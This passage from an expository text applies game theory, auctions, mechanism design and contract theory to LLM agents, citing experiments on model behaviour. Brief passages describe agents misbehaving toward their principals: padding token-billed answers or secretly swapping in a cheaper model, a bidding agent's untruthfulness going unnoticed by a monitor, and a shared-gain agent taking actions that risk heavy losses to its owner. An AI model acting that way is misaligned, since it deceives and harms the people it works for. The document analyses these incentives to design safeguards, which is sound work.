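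A realistic story can also stop a model from working out the mixed strategy. Five models in Yang and Zhang's study found the right strategy in a plainly described matching-pennies game but didn't carry it out. In a similar game presented as a contest between a start-up and an established firm, the models were much less likely to look for an equilibrium. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone makes a luxury product, $15 million if it alone makes an affordable one, and nothing if both firms make the same product. Against a rival that wants it to earn nothing, it should choose luxury 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead chose luxury because it reasoned that the rival would expect the affordable product and try to block it. A rival that anticipated this reasoning would also choose luxury, and the start-up would earn nothing.

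### Giving the agent a random number

A random number from outside the model should let it produce the right mix of actions, provided the model uses it. Yang (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* with a game based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji's horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races each horse once, without knowing which horse the opponent will send. The faster horse wins a point, and horses of equal speed share it.

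Both players picking at random from their remaining horses is an equilibrium. If the opponent does this, each of a player's horses is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's seven, so the player expects 3.5 of the 7 points regardless of the order in which it races its horses.

In every round, the program privately gave each model a randomly chosen horse that it could use or ignore. Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent. The weaker models, such as Doubao 1.5 Pro, ignored the random horse even when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium. Stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, used the random horse more often when the prompt stated this, mainly against each other. Against weak opponents they chose their own horses and won more often, which is sensible because a player can exploit a predictable opponent.

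Foster's models had a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. With it, all six matched the stated probabilities about as closely as a perfect randomiser would have in samples of that size. But in the game, they could choose whether to use it. The table shows the results at the largest prize, in percent.

| Model | Decisions in which it drew a number | Top, without / with the tool | Left, without / with the tool |
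|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 95.0 / 55.0 | 16.7 / 10.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 93 | 96.9 / 52.8 | 46.9 / 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85 | 97.5 / 58.3 | 23.1 / 15.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | 56 | 99.4 / 73.7 | 1.6 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38 | 98.9 / 78.1 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 2 | 99.7 / 99.0 | 14.7 / 9.0 |
| Equilibrium | | 50 | 12.5 |

Gemma could randomise almost perfectly with the tool but rarely used it. Nemotron nearly always drew a number but still played Left more than twice as often as it should. Even when Nemotron, Qwen, Gemini and Gemma had the tool, an opponent who had studied a sample of their choices could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

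Jang and colleagues found that models can describe a distribution, so a developer can ask the model for probabilities and have ordinary code make the random draw. But the probabilities may still be wrong, and a model whose reasoning has settled on Top may assign it 100%. If the developer knows the right mix, prescribing it is safer, as Foster recommends.

### Copies that choose alike

Agents that each choose actions in the equilibrium proportions are still not playing the equilibrium if their choices are correlated. Suppose two copies of a model each play heads half the time but always make the same choice. Each copy's record looks like equilibrium play, but the player who wants a match wins every round. In the lopsided game, if the players chose Top and Left together half the time and Bottom and Right together the other half, Row would average 200 instead of 75, and Column 40 instead of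 60.

The two players in matching pennies have different goals, so their prompts differ and copies of the same model don't have to choose alike. When the prize was largest, Gemini 3.8 Flash as Row nearly always chose Top because it expected Column to play Left often enough. As Column, it always chose Right because it expected Row to go for the large prize. Two copies playing each other would therefore end up at Top and Right almost every time, and Row would earn 40 instead of the 80 it would get from Bottom.

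The danger is clearest when both players have the same prompt and must choose differently. Suppose each earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. With n options, two players who pick each option with equal probability, independently of each other, earn 1 − 1/n on average, or about 0.96 when the options are the 26 letters of the alphabet. Two copies of a model earn 0 if they always give the same answer.

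Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) ran this game with 16 models and 301 people, using open questions such as naming a city or a colour. Some prompts rewarded different answers, some rewarded the same answer, and some just asked for any answer. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

| Goal | Two people | Two copies of one model | Average over all pairs of models |
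|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Different answers | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The copies answered in separate conversations, without communicating, and agreed because they favoured the same answers. Many reasoned soundly that they should pick something obscure, but copies that look for an obscure city may think of the same one. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy made them mention randomising more often but reduced agreement by only 2 percentage points. Higher temperatures also reduced agreement, but it remained higher than among people.

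When the researchers had models list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models without the list. An outside random number for each copy should do better, but only if the numbers are separate. Two copies that run the same code from the same random seed get the same number and make the same choice. (A shared signal can work if it gives the players different instructions, as the mediator did in Chicken.)

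### Cooperation between similar agents

Similarity may help when both players benefit from reaching the same outcome, as in the pricing game. But telling a model that it is playing against itself has unpredictable effects. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models played 20 rounds in which each could put up to 10 points into a common pot. The pot grew by 60% and the players split it equally, so a player lost 0.2 points for each point it put in.

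When the prompt asked both players to serve the common good, all four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if they were told they were playing against themselves. When it told both players to be selfish, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed about 3 points more if they were told this. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round, and no longer asked for reasoning. Nearly all the differences fell below 1 point, and some changed direction.

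Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, instead told models how similar their opponent's decision-making was, as a percentage. In their theory, if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with probability b. Suppose both shops in the pricing game price high and earn 3 each. A shop that switches to a low price earns 1 if its rival does the same and 4 if it doesn't, or 4 − 3b on average. Switching therefore gains it nothing if b is at least 1/3. Kundu and colleagues call a shared strategy a similarity equilibrium if no such change raises a player's average payoff.

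At b = 0 this is an ordinary symmetric Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players use whichever shared strategy earns them most. In the game where players must choose different actions, that strategy is to choose each action with equal probability, so even exact copies that reason this way need independent random draws.

The reasoning is controversial because one shop's price doesn't cause the other's. It is valid under evidential decision theory, since a shop's choice is evidence of what a similar shop will do. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, so a shop should choose the low price however similar its rival is.

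Six of the nine models followed the evidential pattern in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. The theory puts the threshold at 50% for the payoffs in that game. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and never at 100%.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score gives no information about what the opponent will do, so the predicted cooperation occurred without the condition that justifies it.

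*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how a reliable score can support cooperation without evidential reasoning. Suppose each shop's owner chooses a threshold, and the shop prices high only if the measured difference between the two shops' policies is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn separately for each shop from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both shops always price high and earn 3.

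If A's owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. A now prices high 80% of the time, but B also responds to the gap and prices high only 90% of the time. A gains 0.2 from its own low prices and loses 0.3 from B's, so it earns 2.9. A's change causes B's because it changes the score B receives. The score therefore has to depend on the policies themselves. If it were based on coin tosses, it would stay the same when A's threshold changed, and A could undercut B without B reacting.

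This game also has an equilibrium in which both shops always price low, and learning may lead there. Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks in a more complex game of this kind. Randomly initialised networks that took turns learning to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves, and to respond as profitably as possible to random opponents, reached equilibria with partial cooperation.

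## Auctions and truthful reporting

In most of the games so far, a player's best choice depended on what it expected the others to do. A designer can sometimes write rules that remove this dependence. In a strategy-proof mechanism, reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other report does better, whatever the others report. The designer therefore doesn't need to know what participants believe about each other.

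### Why truthful bids are safe

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 30 to a bidder. The table shows what the bidder earns from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Bid 25 | Bid 30 | Bid 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 27 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 33 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

A bidder's own bid decides only whether it wins, because the highest rival bid sets the price. Bidding 25 instead of 30 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between 25 and 30, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 35 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between 30 and 35, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to it. The same argument works for any value and any other bid, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

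In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so a truthful bidder gains nothing even when it wins. With three bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of one's value, so a bidder with a value of 30 bids 20. But that is the best bid only if the others also follow the equilibrium.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends the second-price auction to any choice among outcomes. Participants report how much each outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the outcome x\* with the highest total. Participant i then pays the harm that its presence causes the others:

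$$p_i=\max_x\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x^*).$$

Suppose several shops must hold a street market on either Saturday or Sunday. Shop A values Saturday at 10 and Sunday at 4, while the others together value Saturday at 3 and Sunday at 8. Saturday is chosen because its total value is higher, 13 to 12. Without A, the others would have chosen Sunday, worth 8 to them, so A pays their loss of 8 − 3 = 5 and has a net gain of 10 − 5 = 5. If A had claimed to have no preference, the market would have been on Sunday, and A would have paid nothing and gained only 4.

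Truth-telling is a dominant strategy because A's value minus its payment equals the total value to everyone, minus an amount that A can't affect. A therefore gains most from the outcome with the highest true total, which the mechanism picks if A reports truthfully.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

A dominant strategy can still be hard to recognise. In the sealed-bid auction, bidding 30 earns nothing at worst, while bidding 35 earns 30 at best, by winning at a price of zero. To see that 30 is the better bid, a bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid, as the table does.

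In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness. A mechanism meets it if, at every point where a participant could first depart from the recommended strategy, the worst result of following that strategy is at least as good as the best result of departing.

An ascending clock auction meets this standard. The price rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder stays or leaves for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. Suppose a bidder values the item at 30 and the price is 20. It earns 0 if it leaves now and at least 0 if it stays and plans to leave at 30. Once the price is above 30, it can't earn more than 0 by staying. The winner and price are the same as in a second-price auction with truthful bids, apart from rounding to the clock's steps.

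### Language models and people as bidders

Some auction formats are harder for people than others, and the same formats are hard for several LLMs. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, updated September 2026) compares five models with people in published experiments. It measures the average distance between a bid and the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures were reconstructed from published summary statistics.

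| Bidders | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2 | 54.9 |

The three large models without extended reasoning did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. Llama did worse in second-price auctions, and GPT-5-mini made too few errors to compare. When people err in second-price auctions, they usually bid above their value. Claude did too, but GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama usually erred by bidding below it.

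The clock also helped in a setting where bidders' values were related. GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7% with sealed bids to under 1% with a clock. Claude and Gemini improved too, but for each model only one clock format had enough bids to judge, and that format had only 46. People's error in the same setting falls from 9.3% to between 3.5% and 5.8%, depending on whether they see other bidders drop out.

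The models also won with late bids more often when the auction had a fixed deadline. In a simulated online marketplace, the winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed deadline, compared with 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction. Field studies of eBay and early Amazon auctions also found more late bidding under a fixed deadline.

A designer could therefore use such models to guess which of two formats people will find harder, but not to predict revenue, which depends on the size and direction of the errors.

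### What the clock and the prompt change

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, looked more closely at why LLMs misbid. They ran auctions with three bidders, each with a private value drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 49. They chose four older models because these still make mistakes. In the clock version, the price rose by 50 cents at a time, and bidders didn't learn when others dropped out. The table shows the average bid minus the bidder's value, in dollars.

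| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Claude's average with sealed bids looks good partly because bids above and below its value for the item cancel out. Its typical bid was about $2 away from that value.

These errors cost the bidders little. Against two truthful rivals, a bidder with a value of 30 expects to earn about $3.75, and bidding 3.3 too low reduces this by about 13 cents. Bidding 3.3 too high would cost about 15 cents, so a quantal responder, which makes expensive mistakes less often, would overbid almost as often as it underbids, but GPT-4o's errors are more one-sided than that.

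The models' written plans suggest another explanation, that GPT-4o applied a familiar strategy whether or not it suited the payment rule. The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible in a first-price auction. Such a plan appeared in 66% of GPT-4o's first-price auctions, 68% of its second-price auctions and 60% of its third-price auctions.

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bid and changed only the explanation in the prompt. The table gives the average distance, in dollars, between bid and value for 5 of the 20 changes they tested.

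| Addition to the prompt | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if you win or lose, and says your bid doesn't set the price | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| Says only that your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Asks for the worst case of each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| Tells the model to be risk-averse | 3.20 | 4.71 |

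The effects of the two helpful additions were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but not at the 5% level after correcting for all 20 tests. Asking about other bidders probably hurts because it draws attention to something irrelevant in this auction.

The models' plans did not reliably indicate whether an addition had improved their bids. Asking for worst cases raised the share of plans that discussed them from 2% to 43% but did not detectably improve bids. The sentence about winning and paying did improve bids, but none of the 600 plans written with it repeated its point.

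Newer models had little to gain from these additions, because GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by only 3 cents on average with the standard description. But another accurate description, which called the winner's payment a "price to win" set by the other bids, raised Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70. In 145 plans, most of them written under this description, Sonnet 5 derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction instead. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A model that reasons well can therefore still misbid if it misreads the rules.

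### When the format carries the guarantee

A clock auction removes the need for most of the reasoning a bidder would otherwise have to do. The bidder needs to know its value, prefer more money to less, and compare its value with the current price. It doesn't need to predict its rivals or understand why the strategy is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped out within 27 cents of its value on average when its plan stated the correct rule, and within 43 cents when it didn't. Its sealed bids were much further from its value in both cases.

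The clock format still can't make up for unreliable answers. If the price rises in steps of 50 cents, a bidder with a value of $30 must answer about 60 questions before it should leave. A model with a 1% chance of leaving by mistake at each question has only a 55% chance of staying in that long. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so they recorded no clock bids for it. If a model can report its value reliably, asking for that value once and letting ordinary code run the clock is safer.

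Models may get part of the benefit from a description of the clock, without being asked the questions. Shah and colleagues told models to treat a sealed bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out of an auction as the clock price rose. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%.

Zhu and colleagues found similar limits in deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning students to schools. Each student applies to the first school on their list, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected students apply to their next choice until nobody is rejected. A rejection doesn't hurt a student's chances at the next school, so ranking schools truthfully is a dominant strategy.

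The prompts listed each student's true preferences, and the models only had to repeat them. They still put between 1% and 8% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. The prompts also included information about which schools were popular, which may have led to some of these errors. Adding a short statement that rejections only redirect an application cut the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%.

In an obviously strategy-proof version, students say one at a time whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. Even in this version, Claude answered wrongly in 16 of 194 decisions, while GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors. This simpler format exists only for certain patterns of school priorities, so designers can't always choose it.

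Some auctions have no dominant strategy, so the outcome depends on how well the bidder reasons. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of that value. The winner is usually someone whose estimate was too high, and a bidder who ignores this tends to lose money. GPT-5-mini was nearly perfect when values were private, but in common-value auctions it had errors of 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules.

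### Efficient outcomes from untruthful bids

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a sealed-bid VCG auction 30 times with each of two Llama models. For a single item, this is a second-price auction. In their example, the three bidders value the item at 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the allocation was efficient in every trial, meaning that the item went to the bidder who valued it most. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 75 to 100 and was exactly 90 only once.

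The outcomes were the same because the gap between the two highest values was large. If the losers bid truthfully, the winner pays the same price with any bid above 65. If the second bidder's value were 80, a bid of 75 would lose, and the item would go to someone who values it 10 less. If that value were 95, a bid of 100 would win at a price of 95, and the winner would lose 5.

A monitor that records only who wins would also miss untruthful losing bids. If the second bidder offered 50 instead of 65, the right bidder would still win, but the seller would receive 15 less. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could replace the model behind an agent and change how truthfully it bids without any visible change in efficiency.

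The experiment included a program that checked each message against the auction's rules before passing it on. Such a program can reject a malformed or late bid, but it can't tell whether a bid matches the bidder's private value. Testing truthfulness requires assigning the values, as an experimenter does, and choosing some that are close together. The score should also measure how far each bid is from the bidder's value, because Llama 3.1 8B was scored 3.3% truthful even though its bids were on average only about 1 below its value.

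### Does VCG fail when preferences depend on the prompt?

Earlier experiments showed that prompts can change how a model ranks outcomes. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that VCG therefore fails for LLM agents. According to its theorem, whenever there are two or more such agents, some assignment of prompts makes truthful reporting no longer dominant for at least one of them. In the proof, an agent that would prefer a different outcome under another prompt gains by reporting the preferences it would have had under that prompt.

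The street market example shows where the proof goes wrong. Suppose shop A's prompt makes it value Saturday at 10 and Sunday at 4, and the others together now value Saturday at 8 and Sunday at 1. If A reports truthfully, the market is on Saturday and A pays nothing, so it gains 10. Under another prompt, A would have valued Saturday at 0 and Sunday at 10. If A reports those values instead, Sunday wins by 11 to 8, and A must pay the 7 that the others lose. A still values Sunday at only 4, so it ends up with 4 − 7 = −3.

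The proof reverses the sign of the payment, so A receives 7 for the harm it causes and ends up with 11. With the standard payment, the misreport is never profitable. Fixing the prompt also fixes the agent's values, so the usual proof that truth-telling is dominant applies.

The thesis is explicit about the limits of its theorem, which proves that a bad assignment of prompts exists, not that it is common. The theorem also assumes that agents know their own values under the prompt they have, and it doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

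Prompt-dependent values cause trouble when the prompt changes them in a way the agent's owner wouldn't accept. Suppose a seller's enthusiastic description raises an agent's value for an item from 30 to 40 in a second-price auction, and the highest rival bid is 35. The agent bids 40, wins and pays 35 for something worth 30 to its owner. It bid truthfully given its current values, so no payment rule can correct the mistake. Values can also change partway through a mechanism with several steps, which violates the theory's assumption that they are fixed.

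As an alternative, the thesis recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms that require agents to look only two steps ahead. It bounds the chance of a departure from honest play by the agent's ordinary error rate plus

$$\frac{T\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where T is the number of decision points, σ is how much prompts shift the agent's values, and δ is the smallest margin by which honesty is the better choice. For GPT-4 it puts the total at 15.7%, or about one action in six, which the thesis considers too high for safety-critical uses.

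If δ is the gap between the worst result of honesty and the best result of departing from it, the bound gives no useful limit for the ascending clock. Leaving the clock early earns 0 and the worst result of staying is also 0, so δ is zero and the bound is infinite.

### Mechanisms that read free text

LLMs also make it possible to run mechanisms whose participants write whatever they like. Suppose a company wants to move its computer systems to a new provider. Several AI agents send in plans, forecasts and evidence, and a model reads them, picks a provider, later judges whether the work succeeded, and sets the payment. Della Penna (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that in 2024 he identified conditions under which one model can do all of this well. These conditions are demanding, because the model must interpret reports accurately and the participants' information must overlap heavily.

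If a provider's report can influence the judgment that determines its pay, even a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that success has a 50% chance and is penalized by the squared error of its forecast. If the recorded outcome doesn't depend on the report, a forecast of 50% has the lowest expected penalty, 0.25. But if reporting 60% leads the evaluator to record success 60% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.24, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

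Della Penna's remedy is to separate choosing a provider from calculating payments. The choice may use every report, since advice is meant to influence it. But the judgment used to pay a provider must be based on evidence that the provider's report can't alter, such as hidden tests, later audits or other participants' reports. Making that judgment in a separate model call isn't enough if the call still reads the provider's report or a summary of it.

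In practice some influence may leak through. Let ε be the most that leakage can change the probability of any judgment, compared with a clean evaluation, and let L be the difference between the highest and lowest payment. The expected advantage of honesty then shrinks by at most

$$2L\varepsilon.$$

The factor of 2 appears because leakage can both lower the payment for an honest report and raise the payment for a dishonest one. With payments between 0 and 100 and ε = 0.05, leakage reduces the advantage of honesty by at most 10. If winning the contract through a misleading report is worth an additional 15 to the provider, the provider is certain to do better by reporting honestly only if the advantage of honesty under a clean evaluation is more than 25.

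Higher payments can outweigh the provider's interest in the contract but not the leakage, because the leakage loss grows in proportion to the payments. Suppose honesty has an advantage of 20 under a clean evaluation, the leakage loss is 10, and the provider's interest in the contract is worth 15. Doubling all payments raises the advantage to 40 and the leakage loss to 20, so the advantage exceeds the combined 35. If the advantage were only 8, doubling would raise it to 16, still below the leakage loss of 20, and no further increase would help. Settling a random half of the cases by a clean audit would help, because it halves ε.

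Judging advisers by a record of everyone's reports together causes another problem in large groups. When many advisers know much the same things, one adviser's report hardly changes the record, so the adviser's reward for honesty shrinks towards zero. Della Penna shows that comparing each adviser with a record built only from the others' reports can prevent this.

That solution relies on the other providers being independent. Even when settlement is separated from the decision, providers can corrupt the record by agreeing to support each other's claims, and a single provider can do the same by entering under several names.

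## Contracts, taxes and hidden effort

In the mechanisms of the previous section, participants report what they know or want. Many jobs given to LLM agents also take effort, such as checking a claim or testing a program, and whoever pays for the work often sees only the result. Economists call this problem moral hazard. One party chooses how much effort to make and bears the burden of it, while another gets most of the benefit. The classical remedy is to make payment depend on the result.

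### Paying for results

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the standard hidden-action model. A principal delegates a task to an agent. The agent privately chooses an action i, which costs it cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. The principal sees only the outcome, receives a reward rⱼ and pays the agent tⱼ. The agent therefore chooses the action with the highest value of

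$$\sum_j q_{ij}\,t_j-c_i.$$

Payments can't be negative, a condition called limited liability.

Suppose effort costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of a reward of 10 from 0.4 to 0.8. A linear contract gives the agent a fixed share α of the reward. The agent then expects 8α − 1 if it makes the effort and 4α if it doesn't, so it makes the effort only if α is at least 1/4. At a share of 1/4, the principal keeps 6 on average, compared with 4 if it pays nothing and gets no effort. If the principal could see the effort, it could pay exactly 1 for it and keep 7.

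Hidden effort can also prevent worthwhile work. If effort raised the chance only to 0.6, it would still add 2 to the expected reward at a cost of 1. But the agent would need half the reward to make the effort, leaving the principal with 3. The principal would rather pay nothing and keep 4.

A principal that is unsure of the agent's costs should offer a little more rather than a little less. In the first example, a share of 0.26 leaves the principal with 5.92, but a share of 0.24 leaves it with 3.04 because the agent stops working. Since overpaying slightly costs little, a principal can learn a good share by trial and error, with regret that grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds. Dütting and colleagues report that for contracts of any shape with many possible outcomes, regret can grow almost linearly.

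### Carroll's case for linear contracts

A linear contract isn't always the most profitable one. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three actions and three possible rewards.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

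The best contract pays the agent 3 if the reward is 7 and nothing otherwise. Under it, the agent exerts high effort and the principal keeps 3.5 on average, compared with 3 under the best linear contract.

But the better contract depends on the list of actions being complete. Suppose the agent also knows a trick that takes no effort and produces a reward of 7 one time in five and otherwise nothing. Under the better contract, the trick earns the agent 0.6 and high effort earns it 0.5, so it uses the trick and the principal gets 0.8. If the agent instead receives half of every reward, the trick earns it 0.7 and high effort earns it 1, so it chooses high effort.

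Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, proved a general result of this kind. His principal knows some of the agent's actions, accepts that there may be any number of others, and judges each contract by its worst case. Under limited liability, the best contract by this standard is linear. The guarantee comes from the agent's own interest. If the agent can secure a payoff of U from the known actions, it will only do something else that pays it at least U. With a share of α, the expected reward must then be at least U/α, so the principal keeps at least

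$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,U.$$

With a half share in the example, U is 1, so the principal is sure of at least 1 on average.

The result depends on limited liability. Without it, as *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (2023) points out, the principal could sell the project to the agent. In the first example, the agent would pay a fixed fee of up to 7, keep the whole reward and so have a full incentive to work.

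Carroll's approach suits LLM agents in one respect, because nobody can list everything an LLM might do. However, it assumes that rewards are never negative, so the worst an agent can do is deliver nothing. An agent with access to a company's files or bank account can do far more harm. Suppose the agent with a quarter share finds an action that yields 20 half the time and a loss of 100 otherwise. It shares the gain but not the loss, so it expects 2.5, compared with 1 from honest effort, while the principal expects to lose 42.5. A contract that gives the agent a share of the results therefore also needs separate limits on what the agent can do.

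### Taxes on visible actions

A principal that can observe actions can tax them directly. *Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) studies games in which each player controls some true-or-false variables and has a goal written as a logical formula. Players care first about their goal and only then about costs. A designer taxes actions so that equilibrium play meets the designer's own objective.

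In a version of their first example, agent 2 must write a report in format Q or format R, and agent 1 can use only format Q. Agent 2 pays 10 to write in Q and nothing to write in R, so it chooses R and agent 1 fails. A tax of 11 on R makes Q cheaper, so agent 2 switches to Q and both agents reach their goals. But no tax could stop agent 2 from writing a report, because players in this model never give up an achievable goal to save money. Taxes can only select among outcomes that would be equilibria if players cared only about their goals.

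The designer has to know the players' goals, costs and possible actions. A tax of 9 on R would change nothing, and if the designer overlooked a free format S, agent 2 would use that instead. Carroll's principal needs much less information but gets only a guarantee about its average payoff, whereas the tax designer can bring about a particular outcome.

Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, extend the method to games that never end. In their example, two robots on a grid aim never to collide, and the designer wants them to collect apples and deliver them to a basket. In many equilibria, the robots avoid each other but deliver nothing. If the designer needs at least one equilibrium to meet the objective, fixed taxes work as well as any others. If every equilibrium must meet it, taxes that depend on the history of play can succeed where fixed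 taxes fail. For example, the designer could tax a robot more for each round that passes without a delivery.

Hyland and colleagues also show when taxes can remove a finite set of bad equilibria. In each equilibrium, some player must have an alternative that doesn't sacrifice its goal, and the tax must make that alternative cheaper. These moves must not form a cycle for a single player, because its costs would have to fall at every step and still return to where they began. A cycle involving two players is possible, as in matching pennies. Even the easier problem of deciding whether some tax scheme produces one good equilibrium can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the game.

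### Money for the owner

For an LLM agent, the payment in a contract or tax scheme could be money for its owner, points described in its prompt, or reward during training.

Money is the simplest incentive for theory to handle because the owner is usually a firm that wants more money. The owner chooses the model, prompt and computing budget, and the LLM is part of its technology. Model providers usually charge by subscription or by the token (a piece of text about the length of a short word). Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that an agent paid by the token gains from giving long answers and from secretly using a cheaper model. They study a contract that instead pays a share α of the accuracy achieved.

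The agent chooses between a cheap model and a strong one, and decides how many tokens x to spend on each question. Accuracy rises with x and levels off:

$$q(x)=M\left(1-e^{-k(x-b)}\right),$$

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, k is how fast it gets there, and b is the number of tokens it needs before it gets anything right. At a cost of c per token, the agent's best budget is

$$x=b+\frac1k\ln\frac{\alpha Mk}{c}$$

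if it uses the model at all. A larger share buys more tokens and, above some threshold, usually a switch to the stronger model. For two small Llama models on mathematics problems, the theory puts this threshold at a share of 0.367. According to the fitted curves, crossing it raises accuracy from about 47% to 70%.

The agents in the main experiments were bandit algorithms, and the LLMs only answered questions. After 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each, a LinUCB agent switched to the stronger Llama model at a share of 0.409, close to the prediction. In most other pairings, the learned threshold was also within about 10% to 15% of the theoretical one. The researchers helped LinUCB by giving it the inputs α and ln α, which it needs according to the theory. Plain UCB showed similar trends but learned more slowly. The principal, a UCB algorithm choosing among 21 shares, ended near its predicted best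 share after 3,000 rounds against an already trained agent.

Sreenivas and Larson then let three larger LLMs choose the model and the budget. Each saw the costs, its objective and its last 20 decisions. All three chose the stronger model more often as their share rose, but Qwen and DeepSeek used it too often below the threshold. All three also used too few tokens, and their budgets stopped rising once the share passed the threshold. So the theory predicts the direction of their choices but not the amounts. An owner who wants the most profitable budget would do better to let an algorithm set it.

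### Points in a prompt

The essay-writing experiment showed that models don't always work harder for an outcome they prefer. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether points affect a choice between two actions. Two agents each handle a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, but it must pay a fee k and give up the 0.35 it could earn from a question of its own. It can then post a warning before both agents make their final choices.

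In one version, a program played the partner so that the team succeeded exactly when the model paid for the check. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of this. A self-interested agent should therefore check only if

$$\alpha>0.35+k,$$

although checking benefits the pair whenever 0.35 + k is below 1. Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine values of k. The table shows how often three of them checked near the threshold.

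| Model | Share 0.05 below the threshold | At the threshold | 0.05 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, checked more than half the time at every share tested. Fable checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking lost it points, and Opus in 46.3%, even though both correctly identified the action that earned more points every time they were asked. In some explanations, they acknowledged the loss but put protecting the other agent first. These models resemble the players in Boolean games, who put a goal ahead of any cost.

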